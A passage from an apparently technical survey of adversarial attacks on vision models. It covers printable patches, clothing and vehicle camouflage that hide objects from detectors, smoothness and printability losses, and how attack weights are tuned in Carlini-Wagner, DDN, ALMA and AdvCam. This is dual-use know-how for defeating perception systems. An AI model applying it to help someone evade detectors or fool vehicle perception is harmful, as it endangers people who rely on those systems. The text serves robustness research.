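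*Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (Bagley, Meakin and colleagues, 2025) attributes part of the weakness of physical attacks to this mixing of colours. Colours also mix in software when a program scales a patch to fit a person or shrinks a photograph to the detector's input size. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds the problem of aliasing. When the viewpoint and distance keep changing, a camera samples fine detail too coarsely and records patterns that are not there.

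Printing itself weakens adversarial patches. In tests in *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025), object detectors had an average confidence of 0.97 without a patch. Digital patches reduced this to 0.66, but the same patches reduced it only to 0.90 once printed, less than a quarter of the digital effect. On average, 99.34% of the pixels differed between the digital patch and the print. This figure doesn't measure how much the pixels changed, so the drop in confidence is the more useful result. Pixel values also varied from moment to moment, even in controlled conditions.

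One way to overcome these losses is to make the change larger. Duan and colleagues printed patterns on A3 or A4 paper and took 20 photographs of them from different angles and distances. A standard pixel attack needed a limit of 128/255, half the brightness range, to turn a tree's bark into a "street sign", and the pattern was then easy to see. The same attack failed on the jersey even at that limit.

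Another way is to build the pattern from larger pieces, as Bagley and colleagues do with superpixels, which are irregular cells of a single colour. At each training step, an algorithm groups pixels that are close in both position and colour, and gives each group its average colour. Gradients pass back through this grouping, so the optimiser can adjust both the colours and the boundaries of the cells.

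Bagley and colleagues present superpixels as an improvement on total variation, which in their view produces only smoothed gradients of colour. The row of six pixels suggests a milder criticism, because total variation penalises a ramp and an edge equally. However, using a fixed number of superpixels limits the number of separate areas, which total variation does not do.

They also add a total variation term, with a weight of 2.5, to the detector's highest score for the presence of an object. That score is a probability, so it cannot exceed 1. Their printed formula sums over all pixels, so a single bright pixel on a black patch would add 2.5 × 3.41, or about 8.5, to the loss. Minimising the loss would then tend to leave the patch blank. Their software probably divides the sum by the number of pixels, as the formula in *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned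 Stores* (2025) does. Without the division, doubling a patch's resolution also changes how strongly a given weight penalises variation.

### Printable colours

*Accessorize to a Crime* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2016) used printed, patterned spectacle frames to make face-recognition networks misidentify the wearer. The attackers had full knowledge of the networks but could control only their own appearance, and the light, pose and distance all affected the image the camera captured. Bagley and colleagues credit the paper with adding total variation to the objective, along with a colour term called the non-printability score.

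Three of the researchers wore the frames. When any wrong identity counted as success, they fooled the network at least 80% of the time. When the network had to identify the wearer as one particular person, the success rate was about 88% for two of the wearers and 16% for the third. These results show that a printed pattern can survive the camera, but they don't show how much either term contributed.

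*Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores* gives the score as

L_print = (1/N) Σᵢ,ⱼ |x′ᵢ,ⱼ − c|

where N is the number of pixels and c comes from a list of colours that the printer can reproduce. The formula doesn't specify which colour on the list, but the sensible choice is the one nearest to the pixel. The gradient then pulls every pixel towards its nearest printable colour.

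This term can distinguish an edge from a ramp when total variation scores them equally. Suppose a printer can produce only black and white. Every pixel in the edge row is printable, so the row scores 0. The ramp has four grey pixels and scores 1.2/6, or 0.2. Together the two terms favour flat areas with sharp boundaries. If total variation uses squared differences, it favours the ramp and the terms conflict, because blurring creates intermediate colours that the printer may lack. Real printers reproduce far more than two colours, so the conflict is weaker in practice.

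Attackers who show the pattern on a screen have less use for the score, so Bagley and colleagues left it out of their main objective. They displayed patches on a screen beside life-sized cardboard figures, which kept the pose and placement the same across tests and avoided differences between prints. Their physical results therefore don't measure how printing would have affected the patches.

*Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026) directly studies the colour limits of ink, using palettes measured from real prints, for decals seen from almost straight above. In part of the tests on segmentation models, which label every pixel of a scene, restricting the colours strengthened the attack, and on three of six models the effect was larger than the variation between runs.

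The particular colours seem to matter more than their number. Three random palettes matched for number of colours, lightness and vividness gave results from 0.035 to 0.136. That spread was three times the variation between repeated runs of the optimiser, and larger than any effect of changing the number of colours or their vividness. A score that measures only the distance to the nearest printable colour does not distinguish good palettes from bad ones.

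The tests on object detectors did not distinguish between the two sets of ink. Control patches accounted for much of the apparent success, so covering part of an object with anything of similar size would have had much of the same effect. A comparison of smoothness or printability terms on a detector therefore needs a plain patch of the same size as a baseline.

Restricted colours and less fine detail may also make a patch harder to find. Some defences search an image for rough areas. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes one called local gradient smoothing, which weakens regions where neighbouring pixels differ strongly. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* suggests that a smooth decal with few colours may escape such a search more easily than the unconstrained patches researchers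 usually use to test these defences.

### Training over many views

A smoothness term encodes a guess about what the camera will lose. The attacker can also simulate the losses. Expectation over transformation, the standard method, replaces the classifier term on one picture with its average over many random versions of that picture:

minimise (appearance terms) + λ · average over T of f(T(x′))

Each T is a random transformation. Bagley and colleagues vary the rotation, size, brightness and contrast, and add noise. Other groups simulate creases in fabric or render the pattern on a three-dimensional model. At every step the software draws new transformations, computes the gradient through each one, and averages the gradients.

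Averaging the loss over random shifts suppresses fine detail even without a smoothness term. Suppose lowering f requires alternating bright and dark pixels at fixed places in the camera's view. If the pattern shifts by one pixel, each pixel in it that had to be bright must now be dark. Over many random shifts, these opposing gradients cancel, and only coarser patterns receive a consistent gradient.

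Duan and colleagues use the worst transformation instead of the average:

minimise (L_style + L_content + L_smooth) + max over T of λ · L_classifier(o + T(x′))

Here o is a random background, and T rotates, resizes and recolours the picture. The appearance terms stay outside the maximum, so they measure style and smoothness only on the untransformed picture.

The choice can change which pattern wins. Suppose two patterns have the following margins in three views, where a negative margin means that the attack succeeds:

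| | View 1 | View 2 | View 3 | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern A | −5 | −5 | 2 | −2.67 | 2 |
| Pattern B | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Pattern A has the lower average loss even though it fails in one of the three views. Comparing the worst-case losses instead selects B, which succeeds in all three. AdvCam's classifier term is especially prone to this problem because it has no cut-off, so extra confidence in easy views can outweigh a failure in a hard one. With Carlini and Wagner's cut-off at κ = 0, every successful view counts as 0, so the averages become 0.67 for A and 0 for B, and averaging also selects B.

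Optimising for the worst case works poorly if the range of transformations includes a view in which no pattern can succeed, because the gradient then comes from that view at every step and never from the others. Software can take the maximum only over the transformations it has sampled, so if it samples one per step, the maximum and the average are the same.

Two further methods deal with misplaced textures and blocked views. For clothing that hides people from detectors, Zhang and colleagues make the texture slightly larger than necessary and crop it at a random position in each step, so that the pattern does not depend on exact alignment with the body. In a 2026 study of vehicle camouflage, Liu and colleagues hide random blocks of the texture during training, which keeps the optimiser from relying on a few small areas that a passer-by or a lamp post might cover.

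None of these methods replaces a test of the finished pattern. *AdvScene* (2026) points out that the pattern is fixed once installed, and that its effect then depends on the camera's path, the distance and the surroundings. The average loss over simulated views can be low even if the attack never works along a whole stretch of road.

### How much the term helps

There is only weak evidence that the smoothness term improves appearance. In Duan and colleagues' example pictures, adding it improved the look only slightly in every case. They add that it helps little when the object and the style reference are both already smooth. They still recommend it for physical attacks, but they rely on Sharif and colleagues for this, and their own printed patterns include no version made without it.

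Zhang and colleagues' work also suggests that durability is the better reason for using total variation. They said they were not concerned with whether their clothes looked natural, and they removed the part of an earlier method that produced camouflage patterns, but they kept total variation for the sake of the printed result.

The clearest measurements come from Liu and colleagues' 2026 study. They optimised a texture of 512 by 512 pixels for a vehicle in a driving simulator and viewed it from all sides at distances of 5 to 40 metres. The attack counted as successful when the detector's confidence in the vehicle fell below 50%. The texture had to fool four detectors used in training, as well as others that the optimiser never used. They then removed one component at a time:

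| Version | Detectors used in training | Convolutional networks | Transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 76.81% | 82.08% | 79.99% |
| Without the smoothness loss | 63.67% | 67.90% | 66.45% |
| Without the feature loss | 57.91% | 68.75% | 64.93% |
| Without the detection loss | 40.71% | 41.68% | 46.95% |
| Without random hidden blocks | 69.97% | 75.85% | 73.42% |
| Without the visibility mask | 66.56% | 73.56% | 70.33% |

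Removing the smoothness loss lowered attack success by 13 to 14 percentage points in every column. On convolutional networks, smoothness mattered about as much as the feature loss, which flattens the detectors' inner activations and is part of the attack. Success fell even on the training detectors, so smoothness did more than help the texture transfer to unfamiliar networks, probably because fine detail disappears whenever the simulator draws a distant car.

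The smoothness term can also do damage, as the last row shows. At any moment the camera sees only part of the vehicle, so the detection loss has no gradient on the far side. Total variation covers the whole texture and keeps smoothing the hidden part, which erases patterns that the optimiser found a few steps earlier. The visibility mask prevents this by blocking all updates to hidden pixels. Without the mask, success fell by 9 to 10 points, about two thirds of the drop from removing the smoothness term.

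All of these figures come from the simulator. Liu and colleagues also printed the full design on film and wrapped it around a 1:18-scale model car, and it succeeded 66% to 73% of the time. They did not repeat the removal test with printed designs, so the benefit of smoothness through a real printer and camera remains unmeasured.

Training simulated views of the vehicle texture from many distances and angles, and the smoothness term still helped. This is one result for a texture wrapped around a car, and it may not hold for a flat patch on a person.

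### A minimum variance against blank patches

A completely flat patch has the lowest possible total variation, so a heavy smoothness term can erase the attack. Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, try to prevent this with a condition on the variance. For a patch p, their appearance term is

(μ − 0.5)² + max(0, σ_min − σ) + λ_smooth · ‖∇p‖²

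where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of all the values in the patch, and ∇p contains the differences between neighbouring pixels. The first part discourages very dark or bright patches, which are hard to print. The last is the squared version of smoothness, so it blurs edges.

The middle part penalises a patch whose values vary too little. A plain mid-grey patch would otherwise have a total penalty of 0, but if σ_min is 0.2, its penalty is 0.2. Once σ exceeds σ_min, this part is zero and no longer affects the patch, much like the cut-off in Carlini and Wagner's margin.

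However, the condition rules out a blank grey patch but not a blank orange one, because Yan and colleagues compute σ over all positions and all three colour channels together. A plain orange patch with red at 1, green at 0.5 and blue at 0 has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.41, although every pixel is identical. Its total penalty is 0 for any σ_min up to that value. Computing the standard deviation separately for each channel would rule out the orange patch too.

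In training, the losses that attack the detector should still produce some texture, so the gap may rarely matter. Yan and colleagues found that removing any one of those losses weakened the attack, but they did not try removing the appearance term or its variance condition. Their measured physical tests used a printed patch 24 centimetres wide at distances of 0.5 to 1.5 metres. At that range a camera still records much of the fine detail, so the tests were a weak check on the smoothness term.

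## Setting the weights by hand or by search

A smoothness weight that leaves one patch blank can be too small to matter in another attack, because a weight both expresses how much the attacker cares about a term and converts between terms that come in different units. As with DiffAttack's weights, readers can therefore infer little about the attacker's priorities from the published number alone.

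### Units, values and gradients

Duan and colleagues multiplied the classifier term by λ = 2,000 for their pictures with and without the content and smoothness terms. This weight doesn't measure how much fooling the classifier mattered relative to appearance, because the terms are on different scales. The classifier term is a single log-probability or difference between logits, while the content term adds up squared differences over a whole layer of the feature extractor. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels produces 401,408 activations in each layer of VGG-19's fourth group of convolutional layers. If each activation changes by 0.1, the content term is about 4,014. With λ at 2,000, a logit difference of 2 adds almost the same amount to the objective.

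Only the ratios between weights affect where the minimum lies, so AdvCam's four terms have three independent ratios to set. For example, if the content term were the only appearance term, dividing the whole objective by 401,408 would turn the sum into an average and λ into about 0.005 without changing the best picture.

Comparing the values of the terms isn't enough either, because the optimiser uses only their gradients. Adding a constant to a term changes its value but not its gradient, so it has no effect on the image. The balance between terms depends on the ratio of their weighted gradients. For the pixel in the earlier example, the appearance terms have a gradient of +2 and the classifier term has a gradient of −0.01, so they balance when the classifier term has a weight of 200.

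This ratio changes during a run. A content term or a squared distance has a gradient of zero at the start, when the picture still equals the original, so even a tiny weight on the classifier term is enough to start changing the picture. As the picture changes, the gradient pulling it back towards the original grows, and the weight determines how far the picture moves before the two gradients balance. A style term usually has a large gradient from the first step.

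### Style losses of very different sizes

The strength of the style term also depends on the reference picture. For example, a layer might have one channel and one position, with an activation of 1 for the original. A reference with an activation of 2 has a Gram entry of 4, so the style loss is (1 − 4)² = 9. A reference with an activation of 12 has a Gram entry of 144, and the loss is 20,449, about 2,300 times as large. The Gram matrix squares the activations and the loss squares the difference between Gram entries, so moderate differences in activation become much larger differences in the loss.

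The gradients with respect to the activation are −12 and −572, which differ by a factor of only 48. With the second reference, the classifier term would still need a weight 48 times larger to have the same influence at the start.

In *Style-Aware Normalized Loss for Improving Arbitrary Style Transfer*, Cheng, Jaiswal and colleagues (2021) found differences of this order in networks that restyle any photograph after any reference picture. The Gram losses for different references differed by a factor of more than 1,000. Training normally gives every reference the same weight, so references with small losses had too little effect on the photograph, and those with large losses could make its content barely visible.

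Five volunteers rated the results as good, acceptable or bad. The style loss correlated weakly with worse ratings (−0.167), so worse pictures tended to have slightly lower losses. A low style loss is poor evidence that the style weight was right.

Cheng and colleagues divide each layer's loss by the largest value it could take, which is proportional to ‖G(xˢ)‖² + ‖G(x′)‖². This changed the correlation with badness to +0.165, which is still weak but has the right sign. In the one-channel example, the division brings the two losses to 0.53 and 0.99 but doesn't equalise the gradients, which become about −0.83 and −0.028. The weaker reference's gradient is now about 30 times larger in magnitude than the stronger one's. One activation at the start of a run can't represent a whole picture, but the example is a reason to measure the gradients after rescaling a loss.

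Babaeizadeh and Ghiasi (2018), in *Adjustable Real-time Style Transfer*, trained a separate restyling network for each of several style weights. The best-looking weight varied between style pictures, and some pictures had several good weights. Their own method divides each layer's loss by its running average so that no layer dominates just because its loss is large. The remaining weights are closer to pure preferences, and they accept that these have no correct value because people like different results.

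A λ tuned with a photograph of rust may therefore be much too weak or too strong with a photograph of snow, even on the same sign and target model.

### A case with one variable

A single variable is enough to show how the weight affects the result. Let d be the size of the change to a picture, and suppose the wrong label starts 2 logits behind and gains 4 logits for each unit of change. With a squared distance and Carlini and Wagner's cut-off, the task is to

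minimise d² + c · max(0, 2 − 4d)

The label flips at d = 0.5. Before that point, the slope of the objective is 2d − 4c, which is zero at d = 2c. If c is below 0.25, the minimum is below d = 0.5 and the attack fails. If c is 0.25 or more, the classifier term pushes d up to 0.5 and then stops contributing, so the minimum stays at 0.5 however large c becomes.

Without the cut-off, the term keeps decreasing as the margin grows, so the minimum is at d = 2c for every c. A weight of 1 moves the picture to d = 2, four times as far as needed. The last column of the table shows a case with the cut-off where the wrong label gains only 0.4 logits per unit of change, so the label flips at d = 5. The table does not account for the limits on pixel values.

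| Weight c | d with cut-off | d without cut-off | d with cut-off, slope 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 (fails) | 0.2 (fails) | 0.02 (fails) |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 (fails) |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.2 (fails) |
| 25 | 0.5 | 50 | 5 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 200 | 5 |

A slope ten times smaller raises the threshold a hundredfold, from 0.25 to 25. In general, for a starting gap of m logits and a slope of s, the smallest weight that works is

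c = 2m / s²

The slope counts twice because a smaller slope requires a larger change and also gives the optimiser less reward for each unit of it.

Changing the units alone can change the threshold just as much. Multiplying every logit by 10 makes both m and s ten times larger, so the threshold falls from 0.25 to 0.025, while the best change stays at 0.5. Measuring pixels from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 divides the slope by 255, which raises the threshold from 0.25 to about 16,256 for the same picture. An attacker who copies a weight from another program therefore needs to copy that program's pixel scale too.

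### Carlini and Wagner's sweep

Carlini and Wagner tested their attack on handwritten digits with values of c from 0.01 to 100, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale. They used the logit margin with its cut-off. The attack rarely succeeded when c was below 0.1. When c was above 1, it always succeeded but changed the digits more than necessary.

The first result fits the one-variable case. Each digit has its own starting gap and slope, so the threshold varies between digits, and the sharp step at 0.25 becomes a gradual rise between 0.1 and 1.

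The exact minimum should stay where it is once c is large enough, so the second result comes from how the optimiser gets there. In the one-variable case with c = 100, the first step of plain gradient descent with a step size of 0.01 moves d from 0 to 4, eight times as far as needed. The classifier term is then zero, and the distance term takes about a hundred steps to bring d back to 0.5. With one variable, the overshoot does no lasting harm because the only way back leads to the right answer.

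A picture has thousands of variables, and with a large c, the first steps change them in whichever direction lowers the classifier term fastest. The distance term has almost no effect on these steps. It later pulls the picture straight back towards the original, and that line may cross the boundary between the two labels far from the point on the boundary closest to the original. Carlini and Wagner similarly explain that a large c makes the early steps too greedy. They found no constant that works throughout a run for classifier terms based directly on probabilities.

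They advise using the smallest c that produces the target label. The resulting distortion was within 5% of the best result 70% of the time, and within 30% of it 98% of the time. The best result is only the best among the values of c they tried, so the comparison doesn't measure how far either picture was from the closest possible one that produces the target label.

### Binary search and its cost

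The smallest successful c differs from picture to picture, so an attacker has to search for it. One method starts with a small c and multiplies it by 10 after each failure. After the first success, it repeatedly tries the midpoint between the largest c that failed and the smallest that worked. Each trial requires a complete run of the optimiser.

With the threshold at 0.25, a search from 0.01 goes as follows:

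| Run | c | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | fails |
| 2 | 0.1 | fails |
| 3 | 1 | succeeds |
| 4 | 0.55 | succeeds |
| 5 | 0.325 | succeeds |
| 6 | 0.2125 | fails |
| 7 | 0.269 | succeeds |
| 8 | 0.241 | fails |
| 9 | 0.255 | succeeds |

Nine runs narrow the threshold to between 0.241 and 0.255. An exact optimiser would find d = 0.5 in the third run, so the last six would add nothing. They are worthwhile with a real optimiser because it damages the picture more when c is too large.

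The search assumes that every c above a successful one would also succeed. Gradient descent doesn't guarantee this, since a run can get stuck at one value of c but succeed at a slightly smaller one. Keeping the closest misclassified picture from all the runs is therefore safer than relying on the result of the last run.

When Carlini and Wagner compared classifier terms, they used 20 rounds of search with 10,000 optimiser steps each, or 200,000 steps per attack. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, measured a shorter version with nine rounds of up to 10,000 steps. Although rounds could stop early, untargeted attacks still needed an average of 54,007 gradient computations per handwritten digit. Attacking 1,000 ImageNet photographs took about 35 hours on one graphics card.

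With a single fixed c and 100 steps, the attack took less than five minutes on the same photographs and also fooled the classifier every time, but the average distortion was about twice as large, at 0.99 compared with 0.47 for the long search. Rony and colleagues' own attack, DDN, has no c to search for and reached a lower distortion than either, 0.37, in half an hour.

The drawbacks of a fixed weight were clearer in targeted attacks. The next table shows Rony and colleagues' results for the hardest target label of each picture, with distortions averaged over successful attacks only.

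| Values of c × steps for each | Success, digits | Distortion, digits | Success, photographs | Distortion, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 100 | 31.7% | 2.61 | 66.2% | 2.30 |
| 4 × 25 | 69.9% | 5.01 | 80.6% | 8.73 |
| 9 × 10,000 | 100% | 2.54 | 100% | 2.22 |

The first two rows use the same total number of steps. Dividing them among four values of c more than doubled the success rate on digits, but 25 steps were too few to bring the picture back towards the original, and the distortion nearly doubled. Part of the increase in distortion may come from harder pictures, which count towards the average only when the attack succeeds.

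Rony and colleagues chose the fixed weight by trying seven values of c from 0.001 to 1,000, each with five learning rates, and keeping the combination with the lowest median distortion for each set of pictures. A median mostly reflects typical cases, so a constant can have the lowest median and still fail on many of the hardest targets. The attacks in the last row also had far more steps, so their 100% is not due to the search alone.

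### The spread of the best weight

Rony and colleagues also plotted the best c that the nine-round search found for each handwritten digit. The values ranged from 2⁻¹¹ (about 0.0005) to 2⁵ (32), a factor of 65,536. This range is less surprising given the formula for the one-variable case, where a starting gap 16 times as large and a slope 1/64 as large would together raise the threshold by that factor.

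One fixed weight therefore can't suit every picture. A weight of 32 would be tens of thousands of times more than the easiest digits need and would cause overshooting, while a weight of 0.0005 would leave most attacks short of the boundary. Some of the spread is probably noise, since many weights above the threshold give nearly the same result and chance variation in the run decides which one comes out best. But this noise is unlikely to account for a factor of tens of thousands.

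The best weights also depend on the target model. Classifiers trained to resist attacks often needed a higher c. The formula predicts this if such training makes the logits respond less to each change in the pixels. A researcher who tunes c on an ordinary classifier and reuses it on a defended one may see the attack fail because c is too low, and mistake this for robustness.

### How AdvCam sets λ

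Duan and colleagues search more coarsely, starting at λ = 1,000 and raising it in steps of 1,000, up to 10,000, until the picture fools the classifier. This takes at most ten runs, but equal steps are least precise at the low end. If the smallest λ that works is 1,050, the search stops at 2,000, almost twice as much, whereas if it is 9,050, the search stops at 10,000, only about 10% too much. A picture that succeeds at 1,000 might also have succeeded at 100, but the search never tries values below 1,000.

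Setting λ too high does more harm here than in Carlini and Wagner's attack, because AdvCam's classifier term has no cut-off. Any extra weight changes the image more, as in the third column of the one-variable table. Stopping early can partly replace the missing cut-off. With c = 1 and a step size of 0.01, plain gradient descent passes the boundary at d = 0.5 after 15 steps, then keeps going and approaches d = 2 after a few hundred. Consistent with this, Duan writes in *AdvCam-Hide-Adv-with-Natural-Styles*, the guide to the published code, that the example runs for 4,000 steps to make sure the attack succeeds, but that better-looking pictures can appear earlier in the run.

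AdvCam's other weights are constants that Duan and colleagues take from earlier work on restyling photographs, citing *Deep Photo Style Transfer* (Luan, Paris and colleagues, 2017). That paper gives the style term a weight of 100 relative to the content term. The content term uses one layer of VGG-19, and the style term uses five, weighted equally. The guide to AdvCam's code names the two files where a user can set the parameters but doesn't list their values.

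Luan and colleagues also use λ, but as the weight on a term that keeps the result looking like a photograph by penalising distortions of the original. They compared λ at 1, 100, 10,000, a million and 100 million on one pair of pictures. At the two lowest values, straight lines wobbled as in a painting, and at the two highest, the style came through only partly. They chose 10,000 and used it for every result. Because neighbouring values differ by a factor of 100, the comparison can find the right order of magnitude at best.

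The order of optimisation also mattered. Luan and colleagues first restyled the picture without the photographic term and then added it, because applying it at full strength from the start suppressed the colour changes they wanted.

Constants like these don't transfer easily to an attack. Luan and colleagues had no classifier to fool, so they could balance style and content without an adversarial term affecting the same pixels. Their objective has no total variation term, so it provides no weight for AdvCam's smoothness term. They also divide each layer's style loss by 2N², where N is the number of channels, while Duan and colleagues' printed formula has no divisor. The same weight of 100 is therefore equivalent only if the attack's code includes the divisor. Without it, the style term for a layer with 512 channels would be 524,288 times stronger.

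Searching over all the weights would avoid the need for borrowed constants, but the number of runs grows quickly. Ten values for each of AdvCam's three ratios would take 1,000 runs per picture. A search for λ also has an advantage that a search for the style weight lacks, since a program can check whether the label has changed. Whether rust looks right on a sign is a matter for the eye, which is how Luan and colleagues chose their weight. (Other methods update some weights automatically during the run.)

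### Weight against region size

Duan and colleagues tested different values of λ on 2,000 pictures, with the style and the position of the altered region chosen at random. Raising λ increased the success rate by up to 20%, and enlarging the region increased it by up to 40%.

The one-variable case suggests why the number of pixels an attack can change can matter more than the weight. Suppose one pixel has a slope of 0.4 and the wrong label starts 2 logits behind. The pixel would have to change by 5, but its range is only 1, so the attack fails at any value of c. Ten pixels with the same slope need to change by only 0.5 each, and a weight of 2.5 is enough. Raising λ allows more damage to the picture's appearance, but it doesn't increase the number of pixels the optimiser can change.

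The two percentages depend on the ranges that Duan and colleagues tried, so they aren't a general ranking. λ varied only tenfold, and a wider range might have changed the success rate more. Random styles and positions also include many unsuitable combinations, such as a texture that happens to support the correct label, so an attacker who chose both carefully might gain less from extra space. A larger region also gives a viewer more altered surface to notice, which success rates don't measure.

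## Weights that adjust during the attack

A search for λ or c repeats the whole attack for every value it tries. Several algorithms instead correct the balance within a single run by checking at each step whether the model still gives the correct label. If it does, the classifier term needs more influence, and if not, it can have less.

### Fixing the size of the change

DDN, the decoupled attack of Rony and colleagues, has no weight because it has no distance term. It separates two decisions that the weighted sum mixes together: in which direction to change the picture, and how far. The gradient of cross-entropy determines the direction, and a single number ε sets the L2 size of the change. Each step goes as follows:

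1. Compute the gradient at the current picture and rescale it to a fixed length.
2. Add it to the current change δ, or subtract it in a targeted attack.
3. Reduce ε by 5% if the current picture fools the model, and increase it by 5% if not.
4. Stretch or shrink δ until its length is exactly ε.
5. Clip the pixels to the valid range and round them to whole brightness levels.

In the one-variable case from the previous section, the label flips at a change of 0.5. DDN starts with ε at 1 and raises it to 1.05, because the original picture doesn't fool the model. The next pictures all fool it, so ε falls by 5% a step and reaches 0.512 at step 15. The next value, 0.486, is too small, and from then on ε alternates between the two sides of the boundary. Since 1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975, each pair of steps lowers ε by 0.25%, and by step 33 the attack has succeeded with a change of 0.5007. The binary search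 needed nine complete runs to narrow c to within a few percent.

Rescaling the gradient also prevents most saturation problems, unless the software has already rounded the gradient to zero. Cross-entropy's lack of an upper limit doesn't matter either, because no other term competes with it.

On handwritten digits, 100 steps of DDN gave an average distortion of 1.46, within 5% of the 1.40 from the long search over c. On ImageNet, with the hardest target label for each picture, 1,000 steps gave 1.22, while Carlini and Wagner had reported 2.22. Rony and colleagues used the same DDN settings on every dataset.

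The method requires setting the size of a change directly. Halving every pixel's change halves the L2 norm, but LPIPS (the distance between deep features) and Gram losses have no such simple rule. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021) extends the idea to other pixel norms but not to perceptual measures, again with no weight to tune.

### A multiplier that follows the label

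ALMA (Augmented Lagrangian Method for Adversarial attacks), a later attack by Rony and colleagues, keeps the penalised form but replaces the fixed weight with a multiplier μ that changes at every step. It works with any differentiable distance. The attack is named after the augmented Lagrangian method, a standard technique for optimising under constraints.

Let h be the difference-of-logits ratio without its minus sign, so that h is positive while the label is correct and negative once it is wrong. ALMA minimises

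D(x, x′) + P(h, ρ, μ)

where the penalty P is

- μh + μρh² + ρ²h³/6 if h is 0 or more
- μh / (1 − ρh) if h is negative

and ρ controls how sharply the penalty bends. The effective weight on the classifier term is the slope of P with respect to h:

- P′ = μ + 2μρh + ρ²h²/2 if h is 0 or more
- P′ = μ / (1 − ρh)² if h is negative

This slope is greater than μ while the label is correct, equal to μ at the boundary and smaller than μ beyond it. ALMA moves the multiplier part of the way towards the slope:

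μ ← αμ + (1 − α) · P′(h, ρ, μ)

Suppose μ and ρ are both 1 and α is 0.9. If h is 0.5, the slope is 2.125 and μ rises to about 1.11. If h is −0.5, the slope is 0.44 and μ falls to about 0.94.

The one-variable case shows where the multiplier μ should settle. If we ignore the bend in P, the attack minimises d² + μ(2 − 4d), which is lowest at d = 2μ. Only μ = 0.25 puts the picture on the boundary at 0.5. A smaller μ leaves the label correct, so μ rises, while a larger μ moves the picture past the boundary, so μ falls. The value 0.25 is also the smallest c that worked in the previous section, so the multiplier approaches the same threshold as a binary search.

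A textbook version of the technique nearly finishes minimising the sum before each update of μ, which is too slow for an attack of a few hundred steps. Rony and colleagues instead update the picture and μ together. Without averaging, this made μ jump to high values, and the penalty then pushed the picture much further than necessary. On one MNIST digit, the final L2 norm was 2.13 without averaging and 1.71 with α at 0.9, though a single example doesn't show the typical gain. Averaging also makes μ respond more slowly, so they lowered α to 0.5 for runs of 100 steps.

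The algorithm also adjusts ρ. Every ten steps, it multiplies ρ by 1.2 if no picture has yet fooled the model and h has fallen by less than 5%. A larger ρ makes success more likely but generally makes the final change larger.

The user still has to choose the size of the first step, measured in the distance being minimised. Rony and colleagues suggest about a tenth of the expected final distance, and used 0.1 for L2 and 0.001 for LPIPS across all their datasets and classifiers. To use a new distance, one therefore needs a rough idea of its scale. Choosing the step size is much easier than choosing c, which also depends on the picture and the model.

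### ALMA against a searched penalty

For comparison, Rony and colleagues put LPIPS into Carlini and Wagner's attack and searched over nine values of c, with up to 1,000 steps for each. Both attacks fooled every classifier on every picture. The table gives the median LPIPS (lower is better), and its last column gives the number of forward passes through the classifier that the search used. ALMA always used 1,000. The averages are geometric means.

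| Classifier | ALMA | Searched penalty | Forward passes for the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ordinary training | 0.0024 | 0.0239 | 2,332 |
| ImageNet, trained on L2 attacks | 0.0290 | 0.0222 | 7,701 |
| ImageNet, trained on L∞ attacks | 0.0211 | 0.0168 | 6,753 |
| **ImageNet average** | 0.0113 | 0.0207 | 4,950 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 0.0012 | 0.0032 | 4,565 |
| CIFAR-10, trained on L∞ attacks | 0.0101 | 0.0050 | 7,981 |
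| CIFAR-10, trained on L2 attacks | 0.0182 | 0.0064 | 8,101 |
| **CIFAR-10 average** | 0.0060 | 0.0047 | 6,658 |

On average, ALMA did better on ImageNet with about a fifth of the computation, while on CIFAR-10 the search gave a lower LPIPS but took more than six times as much computation. The individual rows suggest that the dataset had little to do with this difference. On both datasets, ALMA did better on the ordinary classifier, but it did worse on all four classifiers trained to resist attacks. Its better ImageNet average comes entirely from a tenfold advantage on the ordinary classifier.

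The search may have done badly on that network because its runs ended early, using only 2,332 of a possible 9,000 passes, far fewer than on the defended networks. ALMA may need longer runs against defences. On the CIFAR-10 classifier trained on L∞ attacks, going from 100 steps to 1,000 cut its LPIPS from 0.0676 to 0.0101, and the LPIPS may not have levelled off by then. For a defended classifier, a search is still worth the computation if the attacker wants the lowest LPIPS.

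When the distance was the colour difference CIEDE2000 instead of LPIPS, ALMA had the lower median on all six classifiers. Success rates differed most for L2 attacks on a digit classifier with an especially strong defence. A search of up to 90,000 steps fooled the classifier on 2.63% of digits, while ALMA fooled it on all of them. The multiplier may not be the only cause, because ALMA also uses a ratio of logits, whereas the search uses the plain margin, which depends on the scale of the logits.

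The colour comparison included PerC-AL, the attack by Zhao and colleagues that alternates between the classifier and colour terms. Its median colour difference on ImageNet was 3.42, compared with 0.63 for ALMA. Rony and colleagues found errors in the original code's colour formula, which produced wrong values and wrong gradients, and confirmed them with published test values. The comparison is therefore poor evidence against alternating between terms. The colour totals that Zhao and colleagues published may also be inaccurate, if they came from the same code.

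Such errors are not rare. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks and found five programming errors. They also found that different implementations of the same attack could give significantly different results. They gave every attack the same maximum number of forward and backward passes, because counting only steps leaves out the extra computation used by restarts and searches over c. They also kept the best image from each run, since many programs return the last one. Without these precautions, an apparent difference between two ways of setting a weight may be due to differences in the programs.

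### Balancing several gradients

ALMA can adjust one weight according to whether the label changes. AdvCam has three ratios to set, and the label doesn't indicate how to balance style, content and smoothness. An attack could adjust the ratios using the sizes of the gradients instead.

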